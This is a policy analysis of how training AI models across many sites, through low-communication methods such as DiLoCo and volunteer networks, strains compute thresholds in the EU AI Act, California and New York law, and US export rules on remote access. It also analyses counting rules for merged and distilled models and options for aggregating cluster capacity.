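# Policy Responses to AI Training Spread Across Many Sites

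## How training is spread out, and which rules this strains

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that AI models need. It appeals to governments because training a leading model has so far taken thousands of specialized chips and well over 100 megawatts of electricity, in facilities that few companies can afford and that are hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both impose duties based on how much computation goes into a model, and some proposals would add duties for anyone who runs a large group of chips. Since 2023, researchers have developed ways to train one model on groups of chips that are far apart and exchange data only occasionally. A single training run can now span several data centers, cloud accounts or countries, or use volunteers' machines. Officials who look for one large facility with one owner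 may miss such a run or find only part of it.

Proposed remedies range from new ways of counting computation to chips that report their own location. How much they are needed depends on who splits a training run across sites and on what a given rule counts.

### One model on many chips

A language model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training is the repeated adjustment of that list. At each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that actually follows, and calculate for every parameter which small change would reduce the error. Engineers call this set of changes the gradient. The usual estimate of the total work is

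$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and C the training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and a training text of a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers use data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the data. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

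Distance slows training at the averaging step. A gradient is as long as the parameter list, and in ordinary training the groups exchange one at every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds to compute and the exchange takes one more, so the chips sit idle for a fifth of the time. Over the public internet the exchange might take 60 seconds, and the chips would then be computing only 6.25% of the time. The delays are much longer for larger models. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers a 671-billion-parameter model trained over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

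Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, got around this by letting each group work alone for a long stretch. Every group takes H "inner" steps on its own copy and its own data. It then reports how far its copy has moved from the version that all groups started from, and the method averages these movements over the M groups:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

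A separate "outer" optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and applies it to the shared model, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates. All groups then restart from the updated model. With H at 500, the groups communicate 500 times less. In the internet example above, they would compute for about 33 minutes between one-minute exchanges, so the chips would be busy more than 97% of the time. Methods of this kind are called low-communication training.

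In the main test, with eight groups and a model of 150 million parameters, this method did slightly better than an ordinary run with the same compute (a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30, where lower means better prediction), even though the copies drift apart while they train separately. Lengthening the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the models tested were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters.

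Later work has narrowed that gap. The original method cuts total traffic but not the peak, since the whole model still crosses the network in one burst. A streaming version sends one fragment at a time while the chips keep computing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that can also continue when some groups fall behind or fail, and that matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of eight data centers, this version needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the ordinary method. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply.

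It is less clear how much spreading out training reduces model quality. Epoch AI infers from measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a centralized one. The DeepMind results for eight groups look better than Epoch AI's estimate. For hundreds or thousands of groups, there is little evidence beyond extrapolation.

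### Distributed and decentralized

Kryś and colleagues fairly complain that policy discussions conflate distributed and decentralized training. In distributed training, one organization controls a single run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. Decentralized training, as with INTELLECT-1, uses computers contributed by many parties, with little or no central control. The terms are still used loosely. For example, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about training across a single company's data centers, which is distributed training under these definitions.

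The distinction matters because a regulator has someone to contact about a distributed run, but may not about a decentralized one. Most decentralized networks still have either a server that merges everyone's updates or an organization that assigns the work and monitors the machines, and authorities can target either one. A pure peer-to-peer network would have neither. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol was purely peer-to-peer by mid-2025, though some developers state that as their goal.

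They raise four concerns about the two kinds of training. One is compute structuring, which means splitting or altering computing work so that each part stays below a threshold. The name comes from finance, where people break a large payment into small ones to avoid reports meant to catch money laundering. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, sort it into three forms:

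- **Sequential:** the developer trains the model in stages, each under a different account or cloud provider, and hands the half-trained model on from one stage to the next.
- **Disaggregated:** several accounts or providers train copies at the same time and synchronize them now and then.
- **Masking:** the developer makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation or a chatbot serving customers.

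Only disaggregated structuring gains much from low-communication methods. Sequential structuring works with ordinary training, and Seferis and Fist consider it the simplest and most economical form. A rule that addressed only slow links between distant sites would not affect it.

The later stages of training suit weak connections especially well. In reinforcement learning, the technique behind "reasoning" models, a model generates many attempted answers for each update of its parameters. The machines that generate them need to send back only the text and its scores, and consumer hardware can do some of this work. Proliferation, the spread of advanced capabilities to more people, is a concern mainly with decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay well behind the leading ones and defenses improve in the meantime.

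Training at small sites is harder to detect because the sites don't stand out. Satellite images and power-grid data reveal a frontier data center, but Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that they would not reveal a site with a handful of servers. Network traffic is also a weaker clue than it used to be, since the contributors to INTELLECT-1 synchronized only about once every 38 minutes.

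The last concern is that authorities could lose the ability to shut a run down. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its parameters, but running it for many users still takes data center chips, and authorities can intervene there. A true peer-to-peer network for training and running models would remove that option. This is the least immediate of the four concerns, and Kryś and colleagues label it speculative in their conference slides.

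Kryś and colleagues point out, however, that spreading compute out does not reduce the amount needed. If anything, it increases the amount, given the losses described above. Whoever has the most chips keeps the advantage, and large companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers come up with. Fast memory, which accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, also favors the rich. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to stay relevant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks Mueller's view as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller holds that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. That seems too strong while a frontier run still needs thousands of expensive chips that somebody has to buy. It would be more convincing if the methods kept scaling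 and suitable chips became common.

### Two kinds of threshold

A compute threshold can apply to a model or to a cluster, and splitting a run affects the two in different ways.

Thresholds per model are based on the compute used to train the model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and SB 53 sets one at 10²⁶. Thresholds per cluster are based on hardware capacity, regardless of how the owner uses it. The strictest that Rahman found is in a 2025 draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s can perform at most 15.84 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

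Suppose a developer runs 4,000 H100s for 100 days at 35% of their top speed, for a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the same run in three layouts, ignoring any loss of efficiency.

| Layout | FLOP per site | Model total | Above 10²⁵ FLOP per model? | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site with 4,000 chips | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 1 |
| 4 sites with 1,000 chips each | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 4 |
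| 250 sites with 16 chips each | 4.8 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 0 |

The model's total training compute is the same in all three cases, so the developer owes the same duties under a per-model rule. But splitting makes the total harder to verify. With four sites or 250, no single landlord or cloud provider has records that add up to 10²⁵, so the regulator must trust the developer or combine records from several providers. A per-cluster rule can fail completely, because with 250 sites of 16 chips each, nobody has to register anything unless the rule counts sites that work together as one. With four sites, the register would list four large clusters instead of one.

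The 250-site layout is also the least efficient. Each site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and the losses from merging so many copies mean the developer would in practice need more chips or more time.

### Three reasons to split a run

Some companies split training runs because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would be fast enough to synchronize at every step, so the run would not need DiLoCo. The plan is hypothetical, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can power them. Microsoft has already linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly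 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes them as a network of sites supporting one job. A company like this puts little strain on the rules because it is easy to identify and locate, and each of its sites is enormous.

Rahman also models a developer who wants to avoid the rules and has ample money. This developer keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second and tells no one about the AI model. In the simulations, it can exceed every threshold now in law or under discussion, at a hardware cost of under $2 million to several billion dollars. The finding that the thresholds can be crossed seems more reliable than the exact figures, because the simulations extrapolate up to 250-fold from experiments with at most 16 copies. Rahman does not say that anyone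 is doing this. The extra expense makes it unattractive at present, and regulation would have to become much tighter to change that.

Volunteer networks are not trying to evade rules. The best-known startups in the field, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, announce their runs publicly. Kryś and colleagues attribute their motive mostly to ideology, namely a desire for open models and a counterweight to the power of large companies. There may be practical benefits too, such as training on private data that never leaves its owner's machines. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest of these runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralized ones, so they fell below the thresholds set for frontier models. If one did cross a threshold, it would be unclear whether the legal duties fell on the people who wrote the software, those who lent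 the chips, or the organization that started the run. A rule aimed at evasive developers could also affect these networks by accident, since the two may look much alike from outside.

The main responses under discussion address different gaps, and most of them bear on one of these actors more than on the others.

| Response | Gap | Actor it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rules for merged, continued or passed-on models | Each contributor's share falls below the per-model threshold, though the finished model exceeds it | Evasive developer, volunteer network |
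| Adding up capacity across sites | Every site falls below the per-cluster threshold | Company with many sites, evasive developer |
| Linking jobs across customers, providers and countries | No provider has records of the whole run | Evasive developer |
| Workload classification | A provider cannot tell training from other work | Evasive developer |
| Limits on links between chips | Many small or less restricted chips can together do the work of a large cluster | Evasive developer |
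| Chip attestation | Regulators do not know where chips are or what they are doing | Evasive developer |
| Registration of small clusters, with whistleblowers and inspections | Small sites appear on no register and leave few outside signs | Evasive developer |
| Liability and licensing for network operators | Nobody clearly answers for a run or can stop it | Volunteer network |
| Triggers based on capability, deployment or company size | Nobody can establish how much compute went into a model | All three |

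## Counting training compute when models are merged, continued or passed on

A per-model threshold works only if somebody can add up the compute used to train the model. This is simple when one company trains a model from start to finish, but harder when one group trains a model and publishes its parameters, another continues the training, and a third merges the result with a different model. Each group may know only how much compute it used itself, and the law has to specify which compute counts and who is responsible for the total.

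### Estimating the total

The 6 in the formula C ≈ 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the text through the model takes about two, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts, N includes only the active parameters.

A developer can instead start from the chips:

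$$C = n \times L \times H \times U$$

where n is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilization, meaning the share of that speed that the chips actually reach. One model in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 50% utilization, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This method suits training across many sites, since each site can report its own chip-hours and a coordinator can add them up.

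Utilization is the least reliable part of the estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models, so a bad guess could make the estimate wrong by a factor of three. The study found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. It suggests that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). A large gap between the figures would also be a sign that the developer had left something out. The Commission is less strict and lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%.

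### Which activities count

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage on general text. The EU AI Act also counts activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which would count only compute that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers would not have to track small items in detail if together they made up less than 20% of the total.

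| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts unless the data are public; rejected samples count too | Mostly excluded, because other developers could reuse the data |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training the "teacher" whose outputs train a smaller model | Excluded | Excluded |
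| Merging several models into one | Every model's compute counts | Every model's compute counts, but a shared ancestor counts once |
| Joining separately trained experts | Every model's compute counts | Only the largest model's compute counts |

Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Leaving out the self-play would have omitted more than 99% of the compute. They would count it because the games depended on the state of the model at the time. Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same issue, and it accounts for a growing share of training compute. By their estimates, fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pretraining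 it, while DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute after pretraining.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. This is practical, but it lets a developer remove a large amount of compute from its total by publishing the dataset.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Providers of smaller general-purpose models, roughly those above 10²³ FLOP, have lighter duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

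The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The threshold may change. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶.

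Under the European Commission's guidelines, any later development by the original provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, belongs to the same model, so a company cannot restart the count by hiring a contractor or switching cloud accounts. An independent modifier becomes a provider if the training compute it uses for the modification exceeds a third of the original model's. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need cover only the modification, but anyone who exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its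 enforcement on them.

California's SB 53 sets a higher compute threshold and has a simpler counting rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, both initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications count toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model above that threshold, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

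New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also covered models made by distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. This rule applied if the larger model was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed this rule and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

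### A chain of four developers

Suppose A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B continues the training with another 3 × 10²⁴. C then merges B's model with one that D trained independently with 4 × 10²⁴. The merged model's training compute totals 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though none of the four used as much as 10²⁵. Merging itself takes almost no compute. Averaging two models of 100 billion parameters takes less than a trillion operations, which an H100 at peak speed can do in about a millisecond.

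If all four release their models in the EU under open-source licenses, the position is as follows.

| Developer | Own compute (FLOP) | Model's total (FLOP) | Duties under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | Copyright policy and data summary |
| B | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | The same, for its own additions only |
| D | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Copyright policy and data summary |
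| C | Almost none | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties, if C is the provider |

B is a provider because it used half as much compute as A, well over a third. C's position is less clear. Read literally, the one-third test counts only the compute C used for the modification, which is close to zero. The merged model would then be above the threshold with no new provider responsible for it. But if D's training counts as part of the modification, C has added 44% to the compute behind B's model and meets the test. This seems the better reading because the European Commission includes the training behind merged parameters in a model's total and treats one third only as an indicator of a significant change. However, the guidelines do not explicitly say that such training counts towards the modification.

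If C is the provider, it must carry out the same evaluations and security measures as a frontier company, despite having spent almost nothing on computing. C could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It would probably have a good case, since merging generally adds less capability than the extra compute would suggest. The presumption might not apply at all, because it covers only totals above 10²⁵, and with a 30% margin C could in good faith estimate the total at exactly 10²⁵.

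Nobody in this chain has duties under the California or New York laws, because the total is 13% of the 10²⁶ threshold. If every figure were ten times larger, the merged model would reach 1.3 × 10²⁶, but the duties might still not apply to anyone. The text from the New York State Senate counts the original training run and any changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". D's separate run does not clearly fit either description. The text also defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and none of the four has. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York borrowed its categories of developer from California, so the problem probably exists there too. Cooley still advises companies that materially modify frontier models to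 check whether the law covers them.

### Where the count breaks down

The one-third test has a gap even when no models are merged. If one developer adds 30% to the training compute of A's model and another adds 30% to the result, the total reaches 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither becomes a provider if each measures its addition against the model it received. The Commission could close this gap by measuring all the changes together against the last model that had a provider. It expects few modifiers to reach a third at present, so this is mostly a future problem.

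Separately trained experts matter more for distributed training, because groups training different experts don't need to communicate until they join the experts. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, joined in a mixture of experts. They would count 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, arguing that joining mostly combines abilities the models already have. If C joined B's and D's models this way, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴ by their method and 1.3 × 10²⁵ by the Commission's. They concede that their method could let developers hide compute, which seems a strong reason to prefer the Commission's sum for training spread over many sites.

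Neither method covers models that merely work together. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which six openly available models, using one another's answers, beat GPT-4o on a test of chat responses. The experiment changed no parameters, so there was no new training to count.

Distillation leaves the largest gap. Harned points out that a company could use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher model that it never offers in the EU, then use the teacher to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold and is nearly as capable. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover unreleased models, and the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market. Whether training a student model is such a use is an open question. But adding the teacher's full training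 compute to the student's would be too harsh, since anyone who fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would have to count all of it. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to divide up the teacher's compute. New York's $5 million floor would have spared small projects, but its definition also required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a regulator would have to establish by testing.

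Open-weight models often come without a training history, so people who download one can count its parameters but not the tokens used to train it. A compute estimate based on size alone could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Among the European Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developers used 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the larger model.

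Contributors to a shared run usually know only their own chip-hours. They need the total less than B or C do, because they supply updates to a model that someone else releases. When a consortium puts a model on the market, the Commission normally treats the coordinator as the provider, and the coordinator can count the tokens. If a network has no coordinator, finding a responsible party is as much of a problem as counting. This matters little for now, because INTELLECT-1 was below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

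### Making the figures travel with the model

The obvious remedy is to publish a provenance record with the parameters, listing the model's ancestors and the compute spent on each. Unlike a single total, this list prevents double counting. Suppose A trained a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and C merged two descendants of it, one with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training and the other with 4 × 10²⁴. Adding the descendants' totals would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but A's training should count only once, so the correct total is 1.3 × 10²⁵.

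EU law already requires some providers to document their training for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Open-source providers are exempt from both duties unless their models pose systemic risk. As a result, neither A nor D has to tell C anything about compute, although open models are the easiest for outsiders to continue training or merge. Requiring providers to pass on one compute figure and the method used to calculate it would fill much of this gap without ending the exemption.

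A would have little extra work, since the Commission already expects providers to estimate compute before a large run. A commercial developer might object that publishing the figure would reveal something about its methods to competitors. Someone who merges models that are themselves merges would have more work, because they would have to trace a dozen ancestors, some without any records. They should be able to rely in good faith on the figures published upstream. The EU rules may not apply to hobbyists at all, because they cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

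Rules that depend on compute records need a default for when those records are missing. The fixed numbers in the EU's one-third test already work as a severe presumption against the modifier. If B did not know A's total and could not estimate it, B would become a provider at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁴, a limit 60 times lower. This gives B a reason to ask A for the figure, but B cannot make A answer. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have removed the need to ask. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, so modifiers would have needed to know only their own compute. However, the rule applied only if the starting model was already covered, so it would have missed a chain of smaller models.

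Regulators could use size as a rough screen for undocumented models. Even with 36 trillion training tokens, a model needs about 46 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining, so regulators could presume that smaller models are below that threshold and ask for evidence only about larger ones. Presuming that every undocumented model exceeds the threshold would burden small developers needlessly. Regulators would have to add up the parameter counts of a merged model's parents, since averaging models leaves the parameter count unchanged, and raise the token figure as datasets grow. The screen could also miss compute used for heavy reinforcement learning.

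None of this would stop a developer from publishing a false record. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform much better than their reported compute would predict. Finding one could justify an inquiry, but it would not prove that the report was false, because distillation and better training methods can have the same effect.

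## Rules that add up computing capacity across sites

A per-cluster threshold depends only on hardware, so it avoids the problem of false or missing training records. An inspector can calculate a cluster's capacity by counting the chips and looking up their speed. Deciding which chips belong to the same cluster is harder. Under some definitions, an owner can escape the rule by moving half the chips to another building.

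### One building with fast cables

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and capacity of each of their large computing clusters to the federal government. As Harned explains, the requirement applied to single data centers with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can perform 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold equaled about 101,000 chips. But the order did not specify a number format, and an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so using that format would halve the number of chips.

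It made sense at the time to ask about location and network speed. About two weeks after Biden signed the order, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that made both less important for training.

California's SB 1047 later used the same two numbers but, as Harned points out, did not require a single data center. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the executive order by requiring quarterly reports from companies that had or planned large clusters. The proposal also dropped the single data center requirement, and it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to write it.

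The table applies the three definitions to a company with 120,000 H100s split evenly over four sites. Each site has 30,000, too few to qualify on its own.

| Definition | One site | Four sites, 400-gigabit links | Four sites, 5-gigabit links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered, if links between sites count as data center networking | Not covered |
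| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Covered | Covered, on the same condition | Not covered |

Dropping the single-site condition lets a rule count a company's campuses together when fast fiber joins them, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical run over 23 sites, but it does not help with low-communication training. DeepMind's run across four US regions used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, far below either minimum. A rule cannot just drop the minimum speed too, because the internet connects nearly every server in the world. It would need another basis for adding chips together, such as who owns them, who rents them or what they are working on.

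### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, requires a license to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. Until recently, Chinese companies could therefore rent these chips in a third country without a license.

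The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. It requires a company to get a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the company has "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a restricted customer. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller. The bureau reviews license applications case by case.

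The license requirement still applies to the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. A data center in the United States that bought its chips from a domestic supplier has neither exported them nor transferred them abroad, so it appears to fall outside the rule.

A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, at one data center or across "linked data centers", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 at 16 bits, that gives 15,840 TPP, so the limit is

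$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

Multiplying by bit length also removes the ambiguity in the executive order, since an H100 has about the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16. If 758 H100s ran for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) at 40% utilization, they would perform

$$758 \times 0.99 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

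This is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The rule limits capacity, not total computation, so a customer that stayed just below the limit could still pass 10²⁵ in about 13 months. The limit is about 1/130 of the one in Executive Order 14110, but 47 times the 16 H100s at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require registration.

Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided finding out, so a chip seller gains no legal protection by choosing not to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including any indirect owners in the listed countries. A seller that makes these checks but is told a plausible lie may still lack knowledge in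 the legal sense.

A license requirement can also arise after the chips are sold. Suppose a data center buys chips to serve local customers and a year later starts renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved, so the data center's owner or operator needs a license. Operators that were already providing such services when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that building the chips into foreign-made equipment doesn't avoid the rule, which applies however little US content the equipment contains.

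The bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. However, chips that rank products can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running and notice if the work changes, which is difficult from outside.

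The rule is already binding, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to comment on.

### When data centers count as linked

In Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition, data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", including through digital links. The summary gives no minimum speed and does not require the data centers to have the same owner.

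A cloud company that moves jobs among its own data centers clearly fits. Low-communication training across one company's sites probably does too, because synchronizing the copies of the model is a kind of replication, and the summary doesn't require replication to be frequent.

Sites with different owners are a harder case. Suppose four unrelated companies each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese developer, which trains one model on all of them. Each company provides 7.9 million TPP, about two-thirds of the limit, but together they provide 31.7 million. At 40% utilization, the developer could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

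One could argue that the sites are linked because the developer's software makes them work as a single machine. The four companies could reply that they never connected their facilities, and that a tenant's connections between a few rented servers do not turn four businesses into a unified whole. They could add that the sites hardly balance workloads, since each site in an ordinary DiLoCo run works through its own share of the data. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but an operator could reasonably defend the narrow one until the bureau clarifies the point.

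Even on the broad reading, the knowledge standard would probably protect the four companies. Each knows about its own 500 chips and has no reason to suspect that there are 1,500 more. The developer knows the total but is not the party that needs the license. The rule should therefore work well when an operator spreads one customer over several of its own sites, but poorly when a customer spreads its work over several operators. If the developer used the four sites for unrelated jobs, the sites would not be linked on either reading, and the developer could rent all 2,000 chips without anyone needing a license.

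It is also unclear whose use counts toward the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" elsewhere. If two independent Chinese startups each rent 400 H100s in the same data center, their total is 12.7 million TPP. The operator needs a license if it has to add its Chinese customers' use together, but not if each customer has its own limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating computing for customers from the listed countries from computing for everyone else. The firm seems to assume that those customers count as a group.

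An operator might also try to divide its data centers so that they no longer count as linked. In the past, the customer would have lost the ability to train one large model across them. Low-communication methods greatly reduce that loss, although a training run across the divided sites would arguably link them again.

### Adding up by owner, customer or workload

Regulators can choose among three tests for deciding which capacity to add together.

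| Test | Capacity added together | Information needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common owner | All chips that a company and its affiliates own | Purchase records and corporate ownership | A developer that rents from several owners |
| Common customer | All chips that a company and its affiliates use | Verified identities and a total across providers | Customers that use front companies |
| Common workload | All chips working on the same model | Evidence of what is running at each site | Runs that leave little evidence of a connection |

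The owner test is the easiest to apply because companies know what they own and officials can compare their reports with sales records. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau never enforced and has formally rescinded, included such a test. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, certain approved companies could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a group of favored countries. The total included chips belonging to parents and subsidiaries, so a company could not lower it by moving chips to an affiliate. For safety rules, the test is too broad because it adds up sites that never work together, and it also misses the four-company example.

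The customer test would catch that example if someone knew how much capacity the customer rented in total. At present, each provider checks only its own customers. For example, a January 2026 rule makes some exports of advanced chips to China conditional on the recipient using rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Such checks can establish who a customer is but not how much it rents from other providers. To find the total, providers or a regulator would have to combine the providers' records.

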